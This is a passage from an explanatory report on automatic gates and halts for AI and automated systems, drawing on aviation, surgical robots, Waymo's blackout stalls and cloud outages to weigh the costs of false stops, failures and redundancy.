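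DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012) reported that, according to chief investigator Alain Bouillard, the copilots of Flight 447 never understood that they were in a stall. Their inputs made things worse. A pilot can take hold of the controls in a second or two, but the aircraft isn't back under control until the pilot understands the situation well enough to steer. A designer should therefore include the time needed to reach that understanding when measuring *R*.

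A gate that blocks an AI system and alerts a person to take over creates the same kind of handover. A remote pilot who suddenly has to take control of a drone has only seconds to act. The handover may have happened because the drone's sensors failed, in which case the pilot also has poor information.

BEA made 41 recommendations during its investigation, covering pilot training, flight simulators, cockpit design, arrangements for relieving the captain, flight recorders, and search and rescue. It wanted training to help crews recognize and cope with "unusual and unexpected" developments (Werfelman, 2012). The European aviation safety agency, EASA, updated its technical standards for Pitot probes, began work on new certification standards for flight in icing conditions, and was preparing a policy on how crews interact with automation. The authorities were therefore working both to make lost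 speed readings rarer and to prepare pilots to handle them.

### Surgical robots

In robotic surgery, a surgeon at a console controls instruments inserted into the patient through small cuts. If the system detects a fault in itself, stopping the instruments protects the patient from uncontrolled movements but leaves them under anaesthetic with the operation unfinished.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) covers 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration received from 2000 to 2013. In 1,104 of them (10.4%), the surgical team interrupted the operation to restart the system, switch to surgery without the robot, or reschedule. Some teams did more than one of these, so the columns below overlap.

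| Type of report | Reports | Restarted the system | Switched to non-robotic surgery | Rescheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,624 | 334 (3.1%) | 780 (7.3%) | 270 (2.5%) |
| System errors | 536 | 231 (43.1%) | 330 (61.6%) | 133 (24.8%) |
| Video or imaging problems | 275 | 53 (19.3%) | 145 (52.7%) | 94 (34.2%) |

The totals include all kinds of problems, such as broken instruments, not just automatic halts. System errors are the closest to automatic halts, because the robot displayed an error code or put itself into a fault state, which the team could sometimes clear. In more than half of the system error reports, the surgeons ended up operating without the robot.

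The reports allow a crude comparison between a robot that stops and one that moves when it shouldn't. Of the 536 system-error reports, 23 recorded an injury and one a death (4.5%). Of the 1,078 reports of instruments operating unintentionally, 52 recorded an injury and two a death (5.0%). The categories overlap, and a report of an injury doesn't show that the fault caused it, but these figures give no reason to assume that a system error is much less serious for the patient than an instrument moving by itself.

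Timing made a large difference, because a patient who is still awake can usually wait. Staff found 1,019 of the malfunctions before the operation began, and only 22 of these led the team to reschedule or to operate without the robot.

Alemzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that switching from robotic to ordinary surgery is not necessarily harmful. Reported switches were also rare from 2007 to 2013, at about 29 per 100,000 procedures in gynaecology, urology and general surgery, and about 90 per 100,000 in heart, chest, head and neck surgery. The surgeons were already in the room and could finish the operation by another method.

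To shorten interruptions, the researchers proposed monitoring systems that would warn the team of developing problems and guide it through troubleshooting. They also wanted simulators to train teams for technical faults, better controls and displays, and live feedback to keep the surgeon's instruments away from vulnerable tissue.

### In defence of the shutdowns

An engineer who designed one of these automatic responses could fairly reply that it worked as intended. The maker of Viking Sky's engines told NSIA that even a brief intake of air could lead to severe engine damage. The shutdown endangered the ship, but if the engines had kept running without oil, they might have been ruined, and the crew couldn't have saved the ship by restarting one at 2:22. Likewise, if the Air France autopilot had stayed on and used false speeds, it might have crashed the aircraft itself.

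The argument for shutting down an engine when its oil pressure is low is that this protects the engine. But an oil-pressure sensor measures only the state of that engine, not the ship's distance from the rocks. Stopping one of three engines in calm water does little harm, while stopping the last one near a lee shore can wreck the ship. In the formula for choosing between blocking and allowing, *D*, the loss from blocking a right action, therefore depends on what else is still running. A designer could make the last engine sound an alarm and keep running until the captain decides whether to stop it, but that would risk destroying the engine and leave the captain very little time to decide.

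Accident reports undercount the halts that did good, as does the AI incident catalogue that Perez studied. If a ship's engine shuts down in calm water, the crew tops up the oil and restarts it, and the shutdown doesn't lead to a five-year national investigation. BEA also studied other flights on which Airbus A330s and A340s temporarily lost reliable speed readings while cruising, and those flights did not end in disaster. Surgeons performed more than 1.74 million robotic procedures in the United States between 2007 and 2013, the vast majority without problems.

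Some harm from halts also goes unreported. Hospitals and manufacturers don't report every incident, so Alemzadeh and colleagues treated their figures as lower bounds. The three cases are therefore poor evidence of how often halts become dangerous, though they are good evidence of how it happens.

### Starting again

Restarting after a halt is also a hazard, because people approach stopped machines. A technician may be reaching into the robot arm to free a jammed part when a colleague at the control panel decides that the trouble is over. The emergency-stop standard therefore keeps the stop command in force until somebody resets it by hand at the place where it was triggered, according to iTeh. The reset may permit a restart but must not cause one, so the operator has to give a separate command before anything moves.

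The fault that caused the stop may also still be there. Viking Sky's engineers restarted an engine at 1:56 before adding any oil, and it ran for less than three minutes. After the blackout, they kept trying to restart engines before they suspected the oil. About 1,000 alarms had gone off in ten seconds, and the system did not separate the critical ones from the rest. Fourteen minutes passed before anyone began refilling the tanks.

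Even with enough oil, restarting took several steps in the right order. Somebody had to clear the alarm at the engine, start the engine there, and reset the alarm again in the control room before remote control would work. Each further engine then had to match the speed of the first before it could share the load. The ship had an automatic recovery system, but it needed a standby engine, and there wasn't one. The crew had done blackout drills, but had never practised for this kind of blackout.

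Other protective devices could then have stopped the ship again. When the propellers came out of the water between waves, they spun faster and could trip the motors' overspeed protection. The chief engineer controlled the motors by hand, and an electrician stood by to reset them. The engineers left the largest running engine in manual mode because they feared that switching it to automatic would cause another blackout. It shut down again at about 8:46 that evening when its oil pressure fell, but by then two others were running.

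Restarting can also go wrong because the AI system's information is out of date. Suppose the drone's gate fails closed and reopens after two seconds. By then the drone has dropped about 20 metres, is falling at around 70 kilometres an hour, and may be tumbling. A motor command calculated for level flight at 60 metres is now wrong, even if the gate approved it before the failure.

The refund agent has more time but can make a similar mistake. While it is off for the weekend, a clerk pays the most urgent claims by hand. If the agent starts on Monday with Friday's list, it will request some of those refunds again. The expiry times in Das's protocol would force the agent to submit new requests, but the gate would still have to check these requests against payment records that include the clerk's refunds. If the clerk recorded the refunds only in a notebook, the gate could not detect the duplicates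 and some customers would be paid twice.

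## What happened when driverless taxis stopped by default?

A driverless taxi ought to be easy to halt because, unlike a drone or a ship, it stays where it stops, and its brakes will hold it on a hill. Robotaxis also probably provide the largest public record of autonomous AI systems that stop when uncertain. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was operating in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). It has more than 4,000 cars and provides about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, which summarized a Fast Company review of hundreds of pages of public records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix.

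When the software in one of these cars is unsure what to do, the car usually stops and contacts a remote operator for help, according to GSMinfo. That works well when one car needs help, but on December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led a large number of them to request help on the same evening.

### The minimal risk condition

A robotaxi that can't go on should reach what the industry calls a **minimal risk condition**. SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. It is a kind of safe state in which the car is, by definition, stopped.

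The definition does not specify where the car stops. A car with a serious fault may have to stop in its lane, while one with a minor fault may be able to pull over or drive back to its depot. Stopping in the lane is simple for the software, but the car then blocks the lane. Pulling over clears the lane, but the software has to steer through traffic just after something has gone wrong.

"Minimal risk" refers to the risk of a crash, so a car that stops in a narrow street and blocks an ambulance can still meet the definition.

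A car waiting for advice is on hold, in the terms used for gates. It is not strictly in a minimal risk condition, because it is meant to continue its trip, but it blocks the drivers stuck behind it just the same.

### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. But a car may also send Waymo's remote staff a request to confirm that it can cross, and it waits until somebody answers. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026) of a January hearing, Waymo's lawyer said that the company had set up these checks early in its deployment, with a "bias towards" requesting confirmation. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

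This check resembles a gate with a hold that never expires. Oktenli's rule of aborting once a time limit passes would not have helped, because a car that aborts its crossing is still stopped at the junction.

Waymo (2026) told the commission in a filing that signals began failing around noon and that its cars crossed junctions without notable trouble for several hours. It said it started calling some cars back at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting for them at dark junctions.

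At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from reaching a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its ride service about nine minutes later. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo let trips already under way continue because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations.

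Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo knew of 62 retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks and two by first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The county's transportation agency, SFCTA, reported at least 63 retrievals in total.

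KQED and SFCTA also both reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that was the number of stops, not cars. The filing's figures show nearly two stops for every car in the area, so some cars stopped more than once.

The 1,593 stops are only a rough measure of how much the cars obstructed traffic. Waymo pointed out that the total includes cars delayed by ordinary congestion or by other people's erratic driving, and that some of the cars its staff retrieved had parked out of the way. But the total also leaves out stops shorter than two minutes. Since each counted stop lasted two minutes or more, together they lasted at least 53 hours. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic.

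The company at first claimed that even the number of stops was confidential. It released the figure three weeks after an administrative law judge questioned that claim.

Waymo defended its cars' performance in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the blackout. The company said they had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, and it blamed the city's gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage. The blackout also forced the Bay Area's rapid transit system and the city's light rail to cut service, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

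### One help desk for hundreds of cars

In March 2026 Waymo told the city that it employed about 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. That is about one operator for every 43 cars, and presumably not all 70 work at the same time. This may be enough on an ordinary day, because few cars need help at once.

A help desk can quickly become overwhelmed. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, every car gets an answer almost immediately. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five cars a minute, and after half an hour 150 cars are waiting. The next car in line will wait seven and a half minutes, even though each operator is working as fast as before.

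During the blackout, some stopped cars probably also caused others to stop. Cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion, which Waymo listed as one of the reasons its cars stopped.

The formula for choosing between blocking and allowing shows why a cautious rule can become a bad one. Suppose that crossing at the wrong moment causes a crash that costs $50,000, and that waiting ten seconds for an answer costs other drivers $1. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above about 0.002%. If a queue of requests stretches the wait to ten minutes and the car blocks a junction throughout, the cost might be $500, and the threshold rises to about 1%. A car with a 0.5% chance of making a mistake should therefore ask at noon, when the queue is short, but cross without asking at six in the evening, when many other cars are asking, even if conditions at its own junction are the same.

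Testing one car at a time won't show how a queue of requests delays operators. With only one request, an operator answers within seconds and the stop looks harmless. Whether a halt is safe depends on how long it takes to regain control, and that time depends on the size of the queue, so the test has to include hundreds of cars requesting help at once.

Releasing the cars one by one may not work either. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car that has been told to go still can't move until the car in front does, so remote staff may have to release the cars in a particular order. This is difficult if they deal with each car as a separate case.

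Cars running the same software can all fail for the same reason, as the engines on Viking Sky did. Human drivers also hesitate at dark traffic signals, but driverless taxis can all be waiting for permission from the same office.

Waymo has since made two main changes. Staff now get an alert when requests about dead signals surge, and they can mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. The company has in effect decided that during a large outage, some cars should cross without a check they would once have waited for. This seems reasonable given the 7,000 crossings, although a person may have approved some of them.

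### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services during the blackout, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The city's account is hard to reconcile with what Waymo's lawyer told the commission in January. He mentioned a small number of incidents, described the stops in front of emergency vehicles as short, and said the company was still reviewing its logs. In the later filing, Waymo declined to speculate about what first responders had experienced. The city's account deserves more weight because it is more specific and comes from the people who were trying to get through.

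Emergency services had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent almost three hours on these calls, including 53 minutes on hold during one call. Calls to 911 also rose by 40% that day, according to GSMinfo. Six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf, and seven more blocked a road at Alamo Square.

A stalled car can block the road even when a remote operator answers quickly. Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, said at the hearing that operators sometimes can't move the car, so firefighters have to do it themselves. City officials objected to acting as roadside assistance in an emergency, and Waymo agreed that first responders were removing too many of its cars.

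Such obstructions also happen outside blackouts. The day before the hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. San Francisco bus drivers have recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo cars. Missy Cummings of George Mason University estimated that such delays take about 20 minutes on average to resolve, according to GSMinfo's summary.

A driverless taxi that stops in front of a fire station for even two minutes could be dangerous, while a 20-minute stop on a wide, empty street inconveniences almost nobody. A rule based only on the software's confidence could stop the car in both places, because that confidence may be equally low in each.

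### When the car should have stayed still

A collision in San Francisco in October 2023 shows what can go wrong if a robotaxi in difficulty always gets out of the way, as the blackout might suggest it should.

A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, braked and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her 20 feet, according to Occupy SF's *‘Stuck and Confused’ Waymo Robotaxis Snarl San Francisco Traffic During Massive Blackout*. She was critically hurt. California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless taxis, and the state's utilities commission accused the company of covering up details of the accident.

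Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month. The company said in its recall notice that after some collisions the software could make a car pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

Pulling over is usually good after a minor collision, because it clears the lane and protects the passengers from other traffic. But it is a series of actions, and each depends on the software correctly detecting what is around the car. Cruise's software misclassified the collision, so the car pulled over, which would have suited a different kind of collision.

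A gate that blocked all movement after a collision until a person had looked at the camera images would probably have prevented the dragging. It would also leave a car with a scratched bumper standing in the lane, and if an earthquake caused fifty minor collisions at once, the remote staff would face another queue. A designer could reasonably accept these drawbacks, because driving over somebody is much worse than blocking a lane and collisions are rare enough that the staff can usually answer quickly. Dark traffic signals in a blackout are different, since hundreds of cars meet them within a few hours.

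### Fireworks and floods

Waymo's changes after the blackout dealt mainly with dark signals and emergency communications. In 2026 other shared causes stopped its cars in groups.

On July 4, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* reported that, according to city officials, tow trucks took hours to reach them because of the same congestion. A stopped car can therefore leave its safe state by running out of power. An operator may be able to send it on while it still has charge, but once the battery is flat, it has to be towed.

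Flooding also showed the danger of failing to stop. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 cars after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and it later paused service in Atlanta when another car did the same, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026). When heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco on November 18, cars did stop, some of them in the road, and blocked several junctions. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described one standing in a flooded pedestrian crossing while other drivers went around it. Waymo paused its service in the city that morning.

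TuttoTech thought Waymo had chosen to stop its cars when they could not tell whether a flooded street was passable. If so, stopping unnecessarily was a better mistake than driving into deep water, which can sweep away a car and its passengers. But a storm floods many streets at once, so a rule that makes sense for one street can still leave stopped cars blocking a good part of the city.

Waymo's cars also sometimes fail to stop when they should. In December 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 of them after some illegally passed stopped school buses. Hatlestad (2026), a transport campaigner, reports in the opinion article *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026, after three drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway. A default of stopping when in doubt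 doesn't help when the software is confident and wrong, as in these cases, where the cars had no reason to ask for help.

### New rules

A 2024 California law, AB 1777, gave robotaxi companies until July 1, 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. During the blackout, a dispatcher waited more than 50 minutes. The law also provides for emergency geofences, which digitally mark areas that robotaxis must stay out of. TuttoTech reported that from 2028, California will fine companies whose robotaxis obstruct emergency vehicles.

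The phone line addresses only part of the delay. A company could answer every call within 30 seconds and still take half an hour to free a car if its operators are busy or can't move the car remotely. A limit on how long a car may block an emergency vehicle would address the harm more directly, but it would be harder to meet and require companies to share data on how long their cars stop.

Geofences don't depend on anyone answering a phone in time, provided the city can set one up before the cars arrive. During San Francisco's Fleet Week in October 2026, the city kept robotaxis out of its northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. for three days, while taxis with human drivers could still enter. Setting up a geofence in advance suits planned events, but not emergencies like the substation fire. The city's fire and emergency departments have asked Waymo to connect its software to their alerts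 about areas to avoid, but at the March hearing the company would not commit to this.

Cities have little power of their own to make such demands. State agencies regulate robotaxis in both California and Texas, so officials in Austin can do little more than pass residents' complaints to the company. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, has called on makers of driverless vehicles to solve the problem of cars hindering emergency crews, according to GSMinfo.

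Waymo told the California commission in January that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's new rules needed to address. It argued that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals and that it had already found improvements. Six months later, after the fireworks, Mayor Lurie called for tighter state rules and cited both events.

### Crashes the stops may have prevented

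Waymo says its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, including 53.5 million in the San Francisco Bay Area. It also says that its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers do. If that is right, the cars may well have prevented more harm than their stops have caused, even counting the delayed ambulance.

The 88% is the company's own figure, though, and it compares crashes, so it doesn't count cases where a car blocks a fire engine without hitting anything. A per-mile rate also doesn't measure how much people drive. Streetsblog NYC (2026) quoted an expert who warned that robotaxis could lead people to take many more car trips. Futurism's *Beta Tested* reported that Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the benefits of robotaxis might outweigh the burdens they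 put on other road users, but that people should recognize those burdens.

The crash rate also can't show how much of the benefit comes from stopping. Waymo's cars don't drink, get tired or look at their phones, and that alone would prevent many crashes. Some of the 1,593 stops during the blackout may have prevented collisions at dark junctions. Others were probably unnecessary because the car could have crossed safely without an answer, but the total doesn't show how many there were of each kind.

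Waymo acknowledged a similar difficulty in its filing. It said that without an expert's review of each stop, nobody can always be certain that the car needed the help it received. Experts could review at least a sample of the stops, using what the cars' sensors recorded to estimate what would have happened if the car had gone ahead. Outsiders can't do this with the public data. Waymo treats the stoppage data in its quarterly reports to the state as confidential, and the published versions leave out where its cars stopped away from the kerb and for how long.

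## What does a gate cost when it is wrong or out of order?

A gate can stop good actions in two ways. It may wrongly block one of them while working normally, or it may break down and block them all. If a retailer's gate wrongly blocks some refunds, it annoys a few customers every day. A gate that breaks down may cause no trouble for years and then leave every customer waiting at once. Better rules reduce the number of good actions blocked by mistake, and spare gates help when one breaks down.

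### A hundred false stops for each true one

Suppose the retailer's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, including refunds, replacements and changes of address, and one of them is harmful. If the gate blocks 99% of harmful actions and 1% of good ones, it blocks about 100 good actions for each harmful one.

The gate is still useful. Without it, a harmful action takes effect every day, and with it, about once every 100 days. Most stops are false because good actions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. Raising the catch rate to 99.9% would hardly change the ratio of false stops to correct ones, but reducing the share of good actions wrongly blocked to 0.1% would bring it down to about ten to one. The ratio also depends on who is sending requests. If a thief got the agent to attempt 100 harmful actions in one day, the gate would block 99 of them, along with 99 good actions.

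The more actions a job takes, the more likely the gate is to stop it by mistake. If harmless jobs take 20 actions each, and every action has an independent 1% chance of a false stop, the gate will interrupt about 18% of them.

Real gates vary widely in how often their blocks are false stops. In the airline experiment, nearly all of the baggage gate's blocks were false stops, while the cancellation gate had none.

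At $2 each, the earlier figure for an overnight delay, 100 false stops a day cost the retailer $200. A blocked action has about a 1% chance of being harmful. That is above the 0.4% threshold worked out earlier for a $500 refund, so the gate is worth having if each harmful action costs $500. If each cost only $100, the false stops would cost more than the gate saved.

### Gating only what nobody can undo

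The retailer can cut false stops by gating only irreversible actions, such as paying money into a foreign bank account or deleting a customer's records. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 daily actions are irreversible, and these include half of all harmful actions, or one every two days. The gate then blocks about two good actions a day and one harmful action every two days. That is about four good actions blocked for each harmful one, down from 100.

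The other harmful actions now take effect, and somebody has to notice and reverse them. The table below uses assumed costs of $500 for an irreversible harmful action, $50 for a reversible one, and $2 for a false stop.

| Arrangement | Good actions blocked per day | Cost of false stops | Cost of harmful actions that take effect | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | $0 | $275 | $275 |
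| Gate on every action | 100 | $200 | $2.75 | $202.75 |
| Gate on irreversible actions only | 2 | $4 | $27.50 | $31.50 |

Also gating the reversible actions would cost another $196 a day in false stops and prevent about one harmful action every two days. That would be worthwhile only if a reversible mistake cost more than about $396. A mistake might cost that much if nobody noticed it in time. A clerk can correct a wrong delivery address before the parcel leaves the warehouse, but not after a thief has collected it. The retailer therefore has to sort actions by how long they stay reversible and how quickly its staff usually find mistakes.

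Fewer false stops also help the reviewer. Someone who checks 101 blocked actions and finds only one that should have been blocked may soon start approving them without looking.

### Spare gates

Process engineers have formulas for the other cost, which comes from a gate breaking down. In a chemical plant, a safety system might measure the pressure in a pipe and close a valve if it gets too high. The system can fail by not acting when the pressure is too high, or by closing the valve for no reason. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, points out that the international standard IEC 61511 requires designers to set a maximum rate of false stops but gives no formula for calculating it, and that safety engineers often overlook this rate.

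Adding a second valve to the same pipe makes an emergency stop more reliable, because either valve can stop the flow and both have to fail before the plant is in danger. It also doubles the number of false stops, because either valve can close by mistake.

The same reasoning applies to gates on AI actions. The calculation needs four numbers, here with invented values:

- *d* is how often a gate develops a hidden fault that lets harmful actions through: 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years.
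- *t* is the time between tests that would reveal such a fault: one year.
- *s* is how often a gate breaks in a way that blocks everything: 0.1 times a year, or once in 10 years.
- *r* is the time it takes to repair a gate that has broken in this way: 24 hours, or 0.0027 years.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a harmful action | With these values | False stops per year | With these values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
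| One gate | *dt*/2 | 1% | *s* | One in 10 years |
| Two gates, either can block | (*dt*)²/3 | 0.013% | 2*s* | One in 5 years |
| Two gates, both must agree to block | *dt* | 2% | 2*s*²*r* | One in about 18,000 years |
| Three gates, two must agree to block | (*dt*)² | 0.04% | 6*s*²*r* | One in about 6,000 years |

If a gate has a 2% chance each year of developing a hidden fault and is tested once a year, a fault that starts at a random moment lasts half a year on average before the next test. The gate is therefore out of order 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, of the time. If two gates must both agree to block an action, a hidden fault in either one is enough to let a harmful action through, so the chance that a harmful action gets through doubles to about 2%.

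With two-out-of-three voting, a false stop happens only if a second gate breaks while the first is being repaired. The three gates together break 3*s* times a year, and the chance that one of the other two breaks during the repair is 2*sr*, so false stops happen 6*s*²*r* times a year. This arrangement has 25 times fewer misses than a single gate and about 600 times fewer false stops, but it needs three gates and a vote counter, which can also break.

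The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the full formulas from another standard, which also account for repair times and for faults that equipment detects in itself. Without those additions, the formulas give the same chances of a miss as the table.

One false stop in ten years would do the retailer little harm. But if 1,000 delivery drones flew constantly, each with a single gate that broke at the same rate and cut the motors when it did, there would be 100 crashes a year. Adding a second gate that could also cut the motors on its own would raise that to 200. If each drone instead had three gates, and the motors were cut only when at least two of them blocked, there would be about one crash every six years, provided somebody repaired each broken gate within a day.

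### Faults that identical gates share

All these figures depend on the assumption that gates fail independently. Identical gates share a design and often a power supply and rules, so a single fault can disable them all. The beta factor is the engineering term for the fraction of a gate's faults that also affect the others.

Suppose the fraction is 10%. By Ye's formulas, three gates miss 0.13% of harmful actions instead of 0.04%, and produce a false stop about once in 99 years instead of once in 6,000. They are still better than a single gate, but by a factor of less than 8 for misses and about 10 for false stops. The drone fleet would have about ten crashes a year. If the fraction were 100%, three gates would be no better than one.

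Groot (2025), in *Simplified PFD formulae for complex architectures*, counts shared faults twice for a two-out-of-three arrangement because more combinations of gates can fail together. This formula gives a 0.24% chance of a miss. Groot also complains that safety engineers pay too much attention to software tools and too little to defining the beta factor. The results above support him, since changing the beta factor matters more than the choice of formula.

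Several gates can also vote on actions that are hard to judge. If three gates each catch 99% of harmful actions and wrongly block 1% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent, a two-out-of-three vote would cut the retailer's false stops from 100 a day to 3 and its misses from 1% to 0.03%. But three AI models that read the same customer's email may well make the same mistake. A better third gate would be one that doesn't read the email, such as a program that looks up the order.

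### When harmful actions are common

The chance of a miss can mislead when a gate has to act often. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* recommends this measure for equipment that has to act less than once a year, but the retailer's gate meets a harmful action every day. At a 1% chance, the gate would average three or four misses a year, but most years would have none caused by a hidden fault. About once in 50 years, the gate would develop such a fault and let through a harmful action every day until the next test, or about 180 on average.

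The retailer would probably notice before then. It could also send the gate a fake bad refund every morning and check that the gate blocks it. For the faults this test reveals, the chance of a miss would fall to about 0.003%, lower than with three gates tested yearly.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google rents computing and storage to other companies, whose programs use them by sending requests. A software gate called Service Control checks whether each request is authorized and complies with policies such as quotas, which limit how much a customer may use. Each region has its own copy of Service Control.

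On June 12, 2025, all the copies of Service Control crashed. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the crash to a quota check that engineers had added on May 29. They released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the rollout. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed and kept crashing each time it restarted.

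With no working check, the system rejected requests, so the gate had in effect failed closed. Having a copy in each region didn't help, because every copy ran the same code and received the same bad policy, so the beta factor for this fault was 100%.

Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 minutes they had disabled the new check everywhere, using an off switch they had built for it. Most regions recovered within two hours, but the whole incident lasted three, according to Google (2025). In some of the larger regions, the restarting copies all read from the same database at once and overloaded it, much as requests from stalled robotaxis overloaded Waymo's operators, so engineers had to slow down the restarts.

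The outage hit more than 70 Google products, from Gmail to cloud storage. Ventrata's customers had trouble completing web orders and payments. Google's status page was also down, so Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some Google customers also lost their monitoring, which ran on Google Cloud.

Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts and make it fail open, so that it can still serve requests when a check fails. That is sensible for quotas, because if a customer exceeds a limit for three hours, Google may lose some money or have a busier data centre, which is much less harmful than a worldwide outage. Failing open would be a bad rule for authorization, because strangers could then read a customer's files. Google did not specify whether its promise covers both kinds of check, but dividing the program would at least let Google treat them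 differently.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare passes traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its filters scores each request for how likely it is to come from a bot, and website owners can use the scores to block bots. The filter relies on a file that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes to respond to new kinds of attack.

On November 18, 2025, a change to a database's permissions filled a file used by one of Cloudflare's filters with duplicate entries. The filter had room for 200 entries and normally used about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare (2025) called the resulting outage its worst since 2019. Visitors to customers' sites began seeing errors at 11:28 a.m. UTC, and most traffic wasn't flowing normally until 2:30 p.m.

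The same bad file had different effects on different services:

- In the newer version of Cloudflare's software, the filter crashed, and visitors to the affected websites got error pages.
- In the older version, the filter kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Website owners who used the scores to block bots ended up blocking many human visitors, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.
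- Cloudflare's service for controlling access to companies' internal applications rejected most people who tried to log in. Nobody whose login failed reached an application.
- The email filter lost one of its sources of information and became worse at detecting spam, but it kept delivering email.

The older software shows that keeping the program running isn't enough to let traffic through. When the filter couldn't evaluate a request, it still produced a score, and other rules treated that score as evidence of a bot. A filter should mark a missing result differently from a bad one, so that whoever writes the next rule can decide how to handle missing results.

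Cloudflare's own login checks also slowed the repair, because they kept some staff from reaching the tools they needed.

A second outage, on December 5, began when engineers used a kill switch to disable an internal testing tool. The switch had worked on other rules many times, but they had never applied it to this type of rule, and doing so exposed an error that had been in the code for years. For about 25 minutes, the affected customers' websites, which account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, could not serve visitors. Cloudflare (2025) then announced that it would replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in its critical systems, and said some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

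Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a fuller plan. The company had been releasing new software in stages but sending settings changes everywhere within seconds. It decided to release settings changes in stages too, watch for errors, and automatically reverse bad changes. Staged releases address the shared faults that undermine redundancy, because the gates temporarily differ. Cloudflare had sent out settings changes quickly to respond to new attacks, and staging them slows that response.

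Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the work was complete by May 2026. If the bot filter now receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the old one, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. If it has no old file, it lets the traffic through. For other services, Cloudflare chose between failing open and failing closed based on whether reduced service was better than none.

Failing stale would often suit the retailer. A gate that can't read today's refund rules could apply yesterday's, which are probably the same. But old rules are dangerous if the retailer has just withdrawn the agent's permissions because a thief is using the agent. The retailer could apply an old refund limit and still require, as Das does, an up-to-date check that the agent has permission to act at all.

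### Breaking a gate to get through it

On an ordinary day, the retailer would lose less by failing open. Suppose its gate is down for three hours, as Google's was, and about 1,250 actions arrive in that time. If the gate blocks them until it recovers, they wait an hour and a half on average, which costs $375 at the earlier rate of 20 cents per action per hour. If the gate lets them through, about one such outage in eight will include a harmful action. Even at $500 per harmful action, the average loss is only about $63 per outage.

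Security engineers object that a thief may cause the outage deliberately. If a gate fails open, a thief can break it instead of getting it to approve a false claim, and breaking it may be easier. A thief who then gets 100 false claims through at $500 each takes $50,000, which is more than 130 three-hour outages would cost if the gate failed closed.

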